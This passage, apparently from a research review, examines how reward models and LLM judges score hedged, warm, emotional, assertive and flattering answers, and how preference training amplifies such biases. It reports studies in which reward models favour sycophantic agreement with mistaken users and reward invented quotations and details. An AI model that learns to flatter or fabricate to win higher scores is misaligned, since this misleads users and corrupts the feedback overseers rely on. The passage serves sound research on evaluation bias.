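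Old and new reward models are easier to compare fairly using only questions that a model got right when neither answer had a hedge. On these, the older DeBERTa model scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one in 64 to 79% of cases, depending on the subject, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 93 to 100%. In this test, better reward models penalised doubt more consistently than the old one. DeBERTa's bias also looks milder here than in the capital-city test, perhaps because that test used many different hedges and did not pair them with full answers in the same way.

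All of these tests use short answers to questions with a known solution. The expression of doubt makes up most of an answer like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris", and it might matter less in a page of explanation.

### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model converts an answer into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its score from the last of them. Fein and colleagues found that they could remove much of the effect of hedging from these numbers without retraining the model. Their method has four steps:

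1. They give the reward model the same answers in hedged and direct form. For each, they record the activations at the end of the answer, just before the model calculates a score.
2. They average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates hedged wording from direct wording.
3. For any new answer with activations h, they measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h_new = h − α(p · h)p. Setting α to 1 removes it completely.
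4. The reward model calculates its score from h_new in the usual way.

In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w. Removing the direction p therefore subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score, which is the answer's position along p multiplied by the change in score per unit. If a hedge moves an answer three units along p and each unit lowers the score by half a point, the hedge lowers the score by 1.5 points, and removing the direction restores them. The removal also erases anything else that the model represents along p, so it could harm the model's other judgements.

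The repair left the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%, while reducing the loss of accuracy from hedging from 22.6 points to almost nothing. It also affected ordinary answers that the researchers had not written from a template. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where the repair changed which answer scored higher, GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured answers as more uncertain than the previously favoured ones, at 3.29 out of 10 against 2.40.

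The repaired models still responded to hedging. When Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one in 59 to 74% of cases. When it had ranked them incorrectly, it did so in only 23 to 51% of cases, compared with 87 to 100% before the repair. This suggests that the activations already held some information about which answers were doubtful, but that the general penalty for hedging had outweighed it. The pattern was weakest in mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still favoured direct wording for answers it had misjudged.

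Completely removing the direction for confidence can also remove useful information, along with the bias, from a reward model that already links confidence to correctness. In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions they could answer. Full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Setting α to one half left the correlation almost unchanged for Skywork-Llama-8B and raised it from 0.27 to 0.33 for the Allen Institute's model.

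### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to the user's message and tested whether the reward models then scored X highest. They used only questions that a model could answer correctly without the suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored it highest in 24% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, the Allen Institute's model in 58% and the DeBERTa model in 63%.

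The researchers calculated a direction that separates agreement from disagreement and removed it. On BIG-bench, this reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model's own ranking was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, its agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In mathematics, the change made the Allen Institute's model worse on both measures, raising its agreement with mistaken users from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowering its agreement with correct users from 96.3% to 27.6%.

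The difference comes from what each direction represents. Deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" from an answer leaves its claim intact, so a reward model can ignore the phrase and still judge the claim. Agreement is a relation between the answer and what the user said, so whether it is good depends on whether the user is right, and a user's suggestion is sometimes evidence. A single direction for agreement covers agreement with both correct and mistaken users, so removing it discards that evidence along with the bias.

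These results do not measure the effect of warmth, because the agreeing answer was only "The answer is X", without praise or friendliness. They do suggest that correcting a warmth bias would be simple only if reward models score friendly wording the way they score hedges. It would be hard if they score it according to context, as a good rater should when a user has been bereaved.

### Positive and negative wording

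Valence depends heavily on context. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. They then compared the scores with two standard lists that psychologists use to rate the emotional value of words.

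Positive words scored higher than negative ones. One small model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with emotional value among positive words than among negative ones.

When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the relation reversed and negative words scored higher. The reward models therefore gave higher scores to words whose emotion suited the question, as people would, rather than simply adding points for cheerfulness. Some answers scored well on both questions, including noncommittal ones such as "depends", so the penalty for hedging also varies with the request.

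Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual instruction to raters may contribute to the finer distinctions at the positive end. Raters are asked to choose the better answer, not the worse one, and people attend more to good features when asked which option they prefer. Christian and colleagues did not test this idea. Their experiment also deals with the valence of an answer's content, since "love" is a claim about what is greatest. It can't show whether a reward model would score the same fact differently if it were stated cheerfully.

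Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, came closer to that question by rewriting complete answers. They studied an OpenAssistant reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and three other datasets. They first had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and regressed the reward model's scores on these labels. Positive sentiment was among the features that raised the score after training, though harmlessness had a larger effect, adding 2.09 points.

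The researchers then had a language model from Mistral rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. They used a second model to check that the meaning was similar, and focused on answers whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% afterwards.

Of the features examined in the rewritten text, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect on whether agreement turned into disagreement. The odds of this switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer became more positive. Both effects are small. Odds 1.13 times as high would raise a 10% chance of switching to about 11%.

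Many of the pairs were also close originally. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equal in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of them, so a slight change in score could reverse the order. And the annotators had judged only the original wording. An annotator who picked an answer partly because it was friendly might also have switched if the rewrite made it less friendly. The experiment shows that sentiment moves the scores in the expected direction, but not that sentiment affects the reward model more than it affects people.

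### Searching for biases automatically

All of these studies tested features chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues built a search that generates candidate features automatically. A language model reads sample answers with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models add or remove each suggested feature, and the search keeps those that the reward model favors and a strong judge model disfavors. It then generates variations of those features and repeats the test.

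They ran this search on Skywork-Llama-8B, the model whose accuracy fell by 27 points because of a hedge, using 20 kinds of request. The search produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts. The most surprising concerned triple spaces between words. Few of the candidates concerned tone. One was ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!", and another was telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism. The second is closer to sycophancy than to warmth because it expresses approval of what the user is doing.

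The search also led Wang and colleagues to a bias towards invented details, which could make answers sound more knowledgeable. For questions about plausible events that had never happened, one candidate was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. When the researchers tested invented details directly, the details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, enough to win about 93% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge model preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time. This is not a bias towards tone, because the details change what an answer claims. But an answer full of names and quotations also sounds sure of itself, so a language model trained on these scores could learn to sound sure by making things up.

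The short list of tone biases is weak evidence that the reward model has few. The search discards any tone preference that the judge model shares, and it can miss attributes that rarely appear in the sample answers. The search can probably detect a friendly opening, though. When the researchers deliberately gave a reward model a preference for answers that began with words such as "Sure" or "Certainly", the first stage of the search could propose this attribute even when they added a lot of random noise to the scores.

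Simple signs of enthusiasm also seem to do little to raise this model's scores. In a preliminary check of seven formatting features on a broad set of requests, the model gave higher scores only for bold text. Wang and colleagues note that this roughly matches earlier work, in which another reward model gave higher scores for bold text and lower scores for exclamation marks and emojis.

### Copying human taste or exaggerating it

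A reward model could favour a tone because people do, or because training has turned a slight human preference into a strong one. To tell these apart, researchers need people and reward models to judge the same controlled pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared their judgements on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The study used 100 pairs for each feature, made with the double rewrite described earlier. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same collection of Skywork preference data.

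When two answers differed in little else, people tended slightly to prefer the one with less of a given feature (average correlation −0.12), while reward models tended to score the one with more of it higher (+0.36). In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, though, human choices had leaned towards some of the same features. For example, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

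Part of this exaggeration may come from the researchers' measure, which counted how often a reward model scored one version above the other and ignored the size of the gap. Suppose people choose the version with jargon 54.4% of the time when nothing else differs. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score that version higher by ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18 points, in every pair, so the count would be 100%. A high count can therefore reflect a weak preference, though this does not explain why the models gave higher scores to features that people mildly disliked.

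The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for lists, which both the models and humans liked. The sycophancy result is the most relevant to tone because the flattering versions praised the user as well as agreeing. In one example, a plain answer about the benefits of exercise becomes one that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful.

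People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often on average. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model can therefore match people's overall preference for flattery while poorly predicting when they prefer it. Judge models were further from human preferences, choosing the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

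Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by adding training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the model would not drift too far from normal data. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

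For sycophancy, the models' disagreement with people rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The flattering answer was the rejected one in every added example, and these models already favoured flattery less than people did, so the training moved them further from human preferences. A developer who wants to match human choices would call this a failure, but one who thinks people are too easily flattered might not. The test questions can't settle which view is right because they have no correct answers. One, for example, asks whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

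Both repairs were effective against features that are nearly always unhelpful or irrelevant, such as vagueness and the exact wording of a hedge, but they were less effective against sycophancy. Removing a direction treated all agreement alike, as the added examples did with flattery. Neither repair trained the reward model to recognize when a supportive answer is appropriate.

### Warm and anxious answers

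The friendly closing line in programming answers is the only test here that adds warmth to an otherwise unchanged answer, and no test adds distress. The flattering rewrites praised the user and agreed with an opinion, and the positive rewrites changed other aspects of style along with sentiment. The results give little reason to expect warmth to raise scores by a large amount for every kind of request. It could still raise them by a smaller amount, or only when users want comfort.

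The extra length of warm answers could also distort a test. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The DeBERTa model's accuracy in telling correct solutions from wrong ones rose from 50% to 84%, because it favored long answers. The accuracy of the Allen Institute's model fell from 81% to 56%, apparently because its developers had overcorrected when trying to remove a preference for length. Adding a few friendly words changes the length much less, but the same warm rewrite could still score higher with one reward model and lower with another because of its length rather than its warmth.

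The rewriting model's own style could also affect the scores. Fein and colleagues found that scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the typical writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. If one language model wrote the plain answers and another wrote the warm ones, a difference in scores might come from the change of model rather than the change in tone.

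The hedging results suggest that most of these reward models would probably give an anxious answer like "I'm so sorry, I'm really not sure, but I think it's about 90 °C" a low score because of the hedge alone. They don't show whether the apology or the distress also affects the score. Researchers could test this by finding the hedging direction from calm answers, removing it, and then scoring anxious and calm versions of the same fact. If the anxious version still scored lower, hedging could explain at most a small part of the remaining gap.

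## Controlled tests of language models used as judges

Unlike a reward model, which returns only a number, a judge model can follow written instructions and explain its verdict, so a developer can tell it to ignore tone. To find out whether tone affects the verdict anyway, researchers change the tone of one answer and have the judge compare the answers again.

### Emotional versions of correct answers

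In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in judge models, which included the first systematic test of emotional tone. The questions covered mathematics and school science. For each one, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that were meant to be equally correct and complete, but one was clear and the other muddled or oddly phrased. The same model then rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its length and conclusion. Six judge models compared the answers before and after the rewrite, and the researchers calculated:

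robustness rate = comparisons with the same verdict before and after the change / all comparisons

The rates for emotional tone ranged from 0.65 for Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.80 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). When the judges saw the same pair twice, they repeated at least 97% of their verdicts, so chance explains little of the difference.

Each of those rates combines four tones and both answers. The table separates them, averaging over the six judges.

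| Tone | Verdicts unchanged when the better answer has the tone | Verdicts unchanged when the worse answer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 72% | 92% |
| Sad | 36% | 94% |
| Angry | 36% | 95% |
| Fearful | 34% | 95% |

Emotional rewrites often made better answers lose but rarely made worse answers win, so the judges were penalizing emotion. The high figures in the last column don't show that the judges ignored emotion, because a penalty on an answer that is already losing doesn't change the verdict. Fear did the most damage on average, by a narrow margin, though anger had the largest effect on GPT-4o. Cheerfulness did the least damage with every judge.

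ChatGPT kept about 65% of its verdicts when the better answer had a sad, angry or fearful tone, while the other five judges kept between 24% and 38%. Some of this difference may come from a bias toward the first answer, because the released data always put the better answer first, and in another CALM test ChatGPT kept only 57% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

Ye and colleagues connect their results with the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge by feeling. That tendency would explain why the judges penalized gloomy answers, but it would also predict a bonus for cheerful ones, which the judges mostly didn't give.

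### The same test on 2026 judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated CALM's tests in October 2026. They tested two of the original judges and five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. The researchers put the better answer first in only half of the pairs, and they subtracted each judge's ordinary inconsistency from its reaction:

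excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that a judge repeats when nothing changes. In the original study, GPT-4o's consistency rate was 0.998, and the share of verdicts it kept when the emotional tone changed was 0.699. Emotional tone therefore changed about 30 verdicts in every 100 beyond those that would have changed anyway.

Judges' reactions to emotional tone had not weakened, although the judges had improved a great deal in other ways. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two judges from 2024, after the same correction, but at most 6% for the judges from 2026. Emotion was also the strongest bias in the decision models. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was given an emotional tone.

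In most of the other tests, irrelevant changes mainly reversed uncertain verdicts. The decision models changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional rewrites also reversed confident verdicts, so a developer who sends only the doubtful cases to a second judge would miss many of these errors. On roughly a fifth of the emotional prompts, a typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10, which would matter to a developer who used the probability as a training reward.

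### Whether the rewrites made the answers worse

Both answers in a pair were supposed to reach the correct result, so these falls in accuracy don't mean that the judges approved wrong results. The judges switched from a clear, emotional answer to a muddled, unemotional one. Whether that was a mistake depends on what else the rewrite changed in the clear answer.

Some of the emotional rewrites are melodramatic, and others are rude. In CALM's illustration, a frustrated comparison of two numbers adds that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". Another question asks whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". The angry version of the better answer tells the user that this is "not rocket science" and ends with "Get it right!" Claude 3.5 Sonnet had preferred the calm version to the other answer. It described the angry version as more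 precise than the other answer but condescending, and chose the other answer. That verdict is defensible, because the model was instructed to consider helpfulness and an answer that scolds the user is arguably less helpful.

A second problem with that example is that the supposedly better answer says "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before both "litter" and "lever". The angry version repeats the mistake and adds "obviously". Claude called both versions accurate. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the pairs, and the label "better" is doubtful in at least this one.

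The design also made it easy for the better answers to lose, because their advantage was clarity and coherence, which emotional phrases can reduce, especially when the rewrite has to stay the same length. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for the judges that write text, the individual prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a verdict changed. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. A general dislike of emotion would produce a more even pattern, unless some pairs were much closer than others, so the details of particular rewrites probably matter. The researchers note that human judgements of the same items, or rewrites that hold clarity fixed, would help show how much of the effect comes from tone.

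The fearful rewrites come closest to an anxious tone. But the rewriting instruction didn't rule out hedges, so the judges may have marked these answers down for sounding unsure as well as for sounding distressed.

### Emotion and assertiveness in the worse answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested for the opposite bias, a tendency to favor emotional or assertive answers. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both. In one test, Gemini made the worse answer more emotional and the better answer less emotional. In another, it did the same with assertiveness. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

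| Judge | Lost to an emotional worse answer | Lost to an assertive worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.4% | 68.4% |

The first four judges in the table, all general-purpose models from 2025, seldom rewarded emotion, which agrees with the right-hand column of CALM's results. Assertiveness swayed every judge more than emotion did. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, was swayed much more than the others by both.

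Some of the smaller figures may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because the measure counts only changes from right to wrong. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 such changes, but it also made 291 from wrong to right. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers discarded pairs in which a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer agreed with the original human choice. This removed rewrites that had damaged the better answer, but probably also some in which tone alone had changed Gemini's verdict.

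The assertiveness test altered both answers, so it also can't distinguish a preference for confident wording from a penalty for any doubt the rewriting model introduced into the better answer.

### Hedges and boosters

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does separate the two, with a benchmark called EMBER. It uses the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found most often in language model output. GPT-4o inserted these into existing answers. The benchmark's creators checked the results by hand, then tested five judges from OpenAI and Meta.

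In the question-answering part, each judge was given a question, a reference answer and another answer to mark as correct or incorrect. Expressions of doubt should have made no difference, since the judge had been given the right answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked as correct.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, booster | Right, hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, booster | Wrong, hedge |
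|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 91% | 89% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 18% | 17% | 11% |

Hedging made every judge less likely to accept an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The judges caught more errors in hedged answers only because they rejected more answers overall, and GPT-4o also rejected 19 more right answers in every 100. Judges accepted answers with boosters about as often as plain ones, or slightly less often.

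The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured answers with these phrases. This appears to be an error, because the paper's main table seems to swap that model's results for right and wrong answers. The table above instead uses the separate results for the two sets of questions, in which GPT-4 Turbo marked down hedged right answers as the other models did.

Part of the penalty may be fair. About 7% of the inserted hedges were "seems unlikely", which comes close to denying a correct answer, and about 10% were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which comes close to withholding it. But hedges barely affected human annotators. Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, with three assigned to each version, and were right 87.3% of the time on plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Like the model judges, they had the reference answer, which the crowdworkers who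 missed errors in assertive text did not. This small test therefore shows only that people can ignore a hedge when they don't need to rely on it.

The other part of EMBER uses 823 pairs of responses to instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. With no added phrases, GPT-4o chose the correct response 93.3% of the time. When only the correct response had a hedge, this fell to 88.3%. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong response more often than the correct one. The other three judges lost between 7 and 19 points, compared with an average of 23 for the reward models in a similar test. All five judges chose the wrong response less often when it had a booster than when it was plain. They therefore ranked plain wording first, boosters second and hedges last, as the OpenAssistant reward model had done with statements about capital cities.

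A penalty of this kind can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone, they won only 22.8% of the time, a loss of about 1.6 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Two real models would rarely differ so much in how often they hedge, but the result suggests that a well-calibrated model could rank below a less accurate one that never hedges.

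### Marks for single answers

Judges can also score answers one at a time, as a telecoms company might do to check its support chatbot. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six judges this way, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used GPT-4o to alter good answers to 50 questions in eleven ways, including a change in emotional tone or politeness, and the judges scored every version out of 10.

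The judges gave almost all the altered versions lower marks than the originals, but they lowered marks much more for errors than for changes in style. The average mark GPT-4o gave fell from 9.12 to 8.78 when answers were made wordier, and to 4.00 when they contained a factual error. Gao and colleagues count both tone and wordiness as style, and they report that judges were less sensitive to changes in style than to features such as irrelevant citations.

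This is encouraging, but the method could hide a penalty for tone. The researchers say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, and otherwise had it rewritten. If so, an emotional answer that the judge disliked would never have reached the experiment. It is unclear how strictly they applied this rule, because the same model later gave the versions with factual errors an average of 4. Small penalties would also matter less here than in a comparison between answers, where 0.3 points can decide the winner.

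### Attempts to reduce the effect

Having the judge reason before it decides gives mixed results. CALM's judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict and still penalized emotional answers. EMBER had Llama 3 70B reason step by step. In the comparisons, when the correct response was hedged, this reduced the loss from 16.5 points to 7.7. But in the question-answering part, the loss on GPT-4's correct answers grew from 3.0 points to 13.6. Reasoning may help a judge work out which of two responses is right, but when the judge only has to match an answer to a reference, reasoning may let it argue that a hedged answer doesn't commit to anything.

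Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were less biased overall than other judges. The advantage is less clear for tone. Kimi K2, which does not reason at length before answering, was swayed by emotion in the fewest verdicts, and by assertiveness in fewer verdicts than two of the three reasoning models.

Reference answers aren't enough either, since GPT-4o was given one when it rejected those 19 extra right answers in every 100. More detailed scoring rules also seem to do little. Gao and colleagues report that a detailed rubric made judges stricter in general but barely changed the relative penalty for altered answers. Lukassen and colleagues asked the decision models separate questions about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, then averaged the results. Emotional tone still biased all eight models. A halo effect across the six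 judgements would explain this.

The EMBER researchers also tried warning the judge that such phrases "may be deceiving". This hardly changed Llama 3 70B's losses, which were 4.3 points in question answering and 14.2 in the comparisons. This may be partly because the wording encourages the judge to distrust the phrases instead of ignoring them. But clear instructions can also fail. Every prompt in the 2026 tests included an instruction to disregard the order of the answers, and all eight decision models still changed verdicts when the order changed.

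Language model judges can often detect emotional bias when asked to look for it. Given a list of known biases, GPT-4-Turbo identified it in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. Ye and colleagues suggest running such a check before judging, though they did not test whether this improves verdicts.

Retraining may be more promising. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the rejected answer had a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone, and report that this reduced bias overall with little loss of general accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method when they added examples to train reward models, and retraining judges may carry the same risk. A judge that has seen emotion only in rejected answers could learn to penalize appropriate emotion, such as condolences, as well as melodrama.

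### Why voters seem to like cheerfulness more than judges do

Chatbot Arena's voters picked very positive answers over neutral ones more often than not, whereas CALM's judges marked cheerful answers down. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Caoui found that a positive tone barely helped otherwise identical answers, and CALM's judges penalised cheerfulness less than any other tone. They also switched to a worse answer slightly more often when it was rewritten to be cheerful than when it was rewritten in another tone. The judges may sometimes have favoured the cheerfulness itself, or the rewrite may have made a muddled answer clearer.

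The type of task could explain much of the remaining difference between the CALM and Chatbot Arena results. CALM's emotional rewrites all concerned mathematics and science, where encouragement adds little to an answer such as the hundredth term of a sequence. Chatbot Arena also includes casual conversation, and its voters cared little for cheerfulness when the request was about code.

Instructions could also matter. CALM told its judges to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to be "as objective as possible". Arena gives its voters no such list, and they can choose whichever answer they enjoy more. A judge following CALM's instructions might mark down a cheerful answer that it would favour if asked which reply a user would like.

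On Chatbot Arena, cheerfulness appeared mostly where it suited the request, while CALM imposed a tone on every answer, whether or not the tone suited the request. The rewriting may also have made some of CALM's answers less clear.

A basic difference in preferences between people and models seems less likely to be the main cause. In recorded comparisons, AI annotators' style preferences leaned in the same direction as people's, and the apparent differences over sentiment were not statistically reliable. The disagreement ran the other way for the flattering answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, which judge models chose more often than people did.

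To settle the matter, people and judge models would need to assess the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Each pair would contain a neutral and a cheerful answer with the same claims, length and clarity. Half of the questions would be technical and half conversational. For each kind of question, half of the raters would receive CALM's criteria and the rest would say which answer they preferred. If people also marked down cheerful answers to mathematics questions, the type of question would explain much of the disagreement. If judge models favoured cheerful answers only when asked for a preference, the instructions would be responsible. Any gap that remained when the questions and instructions were matched would be a real difference in preference between people and judge models. Repeating the test with CALM's original rewrites would show how much of the penalty came from the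 rewriting.

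## What models learn when trained on such ratings

A slight preference for one tone changes the outcome of only a few comparisons. But training on those comparisons applies the preference to every answer a model writes, so the model can come to use that tone habitually. The size of this effect depends on how strongly training optimizes for high scores and on how much higher a correct answer scores than a wrong one.

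### How training enlarges a small preference

Preference training usually looks for the model that maximises

average of r(y) − β · average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y) is the probability that the trained model does. Both averages run over the trained model's own answers. The second one measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the cost of drifting. The best possible solution is

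π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In other words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that a model's answers differ only in whether they are warm, that warmth adds d points to the score, and that a share s of the starting model's answers are warm. If q is the share after training, the quantity to maximise becomes

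qd − β[q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) · exp(d/β)

If raters choose the warmer answer 55 times in 100, warmth adds about 0.2 points to an answer's reward. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a warm answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that began with 20% warm answers (odds of 0.25) ends with about 65% (odds of about 1.85). The table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

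| β | Odds of a warm answer multiplied by | Share of warm answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by 55/45, the ratio of the raters' choices. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of that ratio. The raters picked the cooler answer 45 times in 100, but a model trained on their average preference with a low β loses most of that variety.

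The example assumes that warmth adds the same amount to every answer's score, that warm and plain answers are otherwise equally good, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches the best solution. Real training often stops before that point. The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

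Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens without assuming that the answers are otherwise equal. Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. Under heavy training, the highest scores matter most, so a few very high-scoring warm answers could make warmth more common even if warm answers scored lower on average. The change is small when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour.

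The researchers tested part of this on sycophancy. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more replies per question, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

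Picking the highest-scoring of several replies can amplify a preference for tone even faster. If 20% of a model's replies are warm and all replies would otherwise score the same, picking the best of five returns a warm one 67% of the time, however small the bonus for warmth. Most replies differ in quality, which would weaken this effect.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the score that stops training from making a behaviour more common. In the example above, it would subtract 0.2 points from every warm answer. They apply the correction only to agreement with false beliefs, where more agreement is clearly bad. To correct for warmth, a developer would need to detect it reliably and decide which requests call for it.

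### When correctness also earns points

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, and that warm answers are correct as often as plain ones. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 and the odds of a warm one by 7.4. The model becomes more accurate and warmer, and the bonus for warmth does not reduce its accuracy.

A conflict arises when a model's correct answers are hedged and its wrong ones are direct. In the earlier invented example, a correct, hedged answer scored −0.5 and a wrong, direct one scored 0. Suppose a model gives the correct, hedged answer to some question 90% of the time and the wrong, direct one 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, training would raise the share of wrong answers to about 94%. But if the model gave the correct answer directly even once in a hundred attempts, that answer would score 1 and soon replace most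 of the others. Training would then mostly remove the hedge, and users would lose its warning on questions where the model is unsure.

All of this assumes the reward model can recognise a correct answer. If it can't, correctness adds nothing to the score, and tone determines which answers become more common. The risk to accuracy is therefore greatest on questions where raters and reward models can't check the answer.

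An automatic check that rewards only correctness gives no bonus for tone, so the share of warm answers should stay about the same unless warm answers are correct more or less often than others. But such a check also affects confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong guess gets zero, the same as an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so the model learns to always guess.

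### Stated confidence before and after training

Zhou and colleagues found more boosters than hedges in the answers of models trained on feedback, and Hosking and colleagues suspected that such training had made Llama 2 more assertive. Leng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by asking models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models gave a range of scores before training and mostly high scores afterwards.

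The researchers proposed two changes to training, both of which use the reward model's tendency to favour high confidence scores as a starting point:

- In PPO-M, they retrain the reward model before using it. They add a random high or low confidence score to the preferred answer in each pair, and do the same with the rejected one. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.
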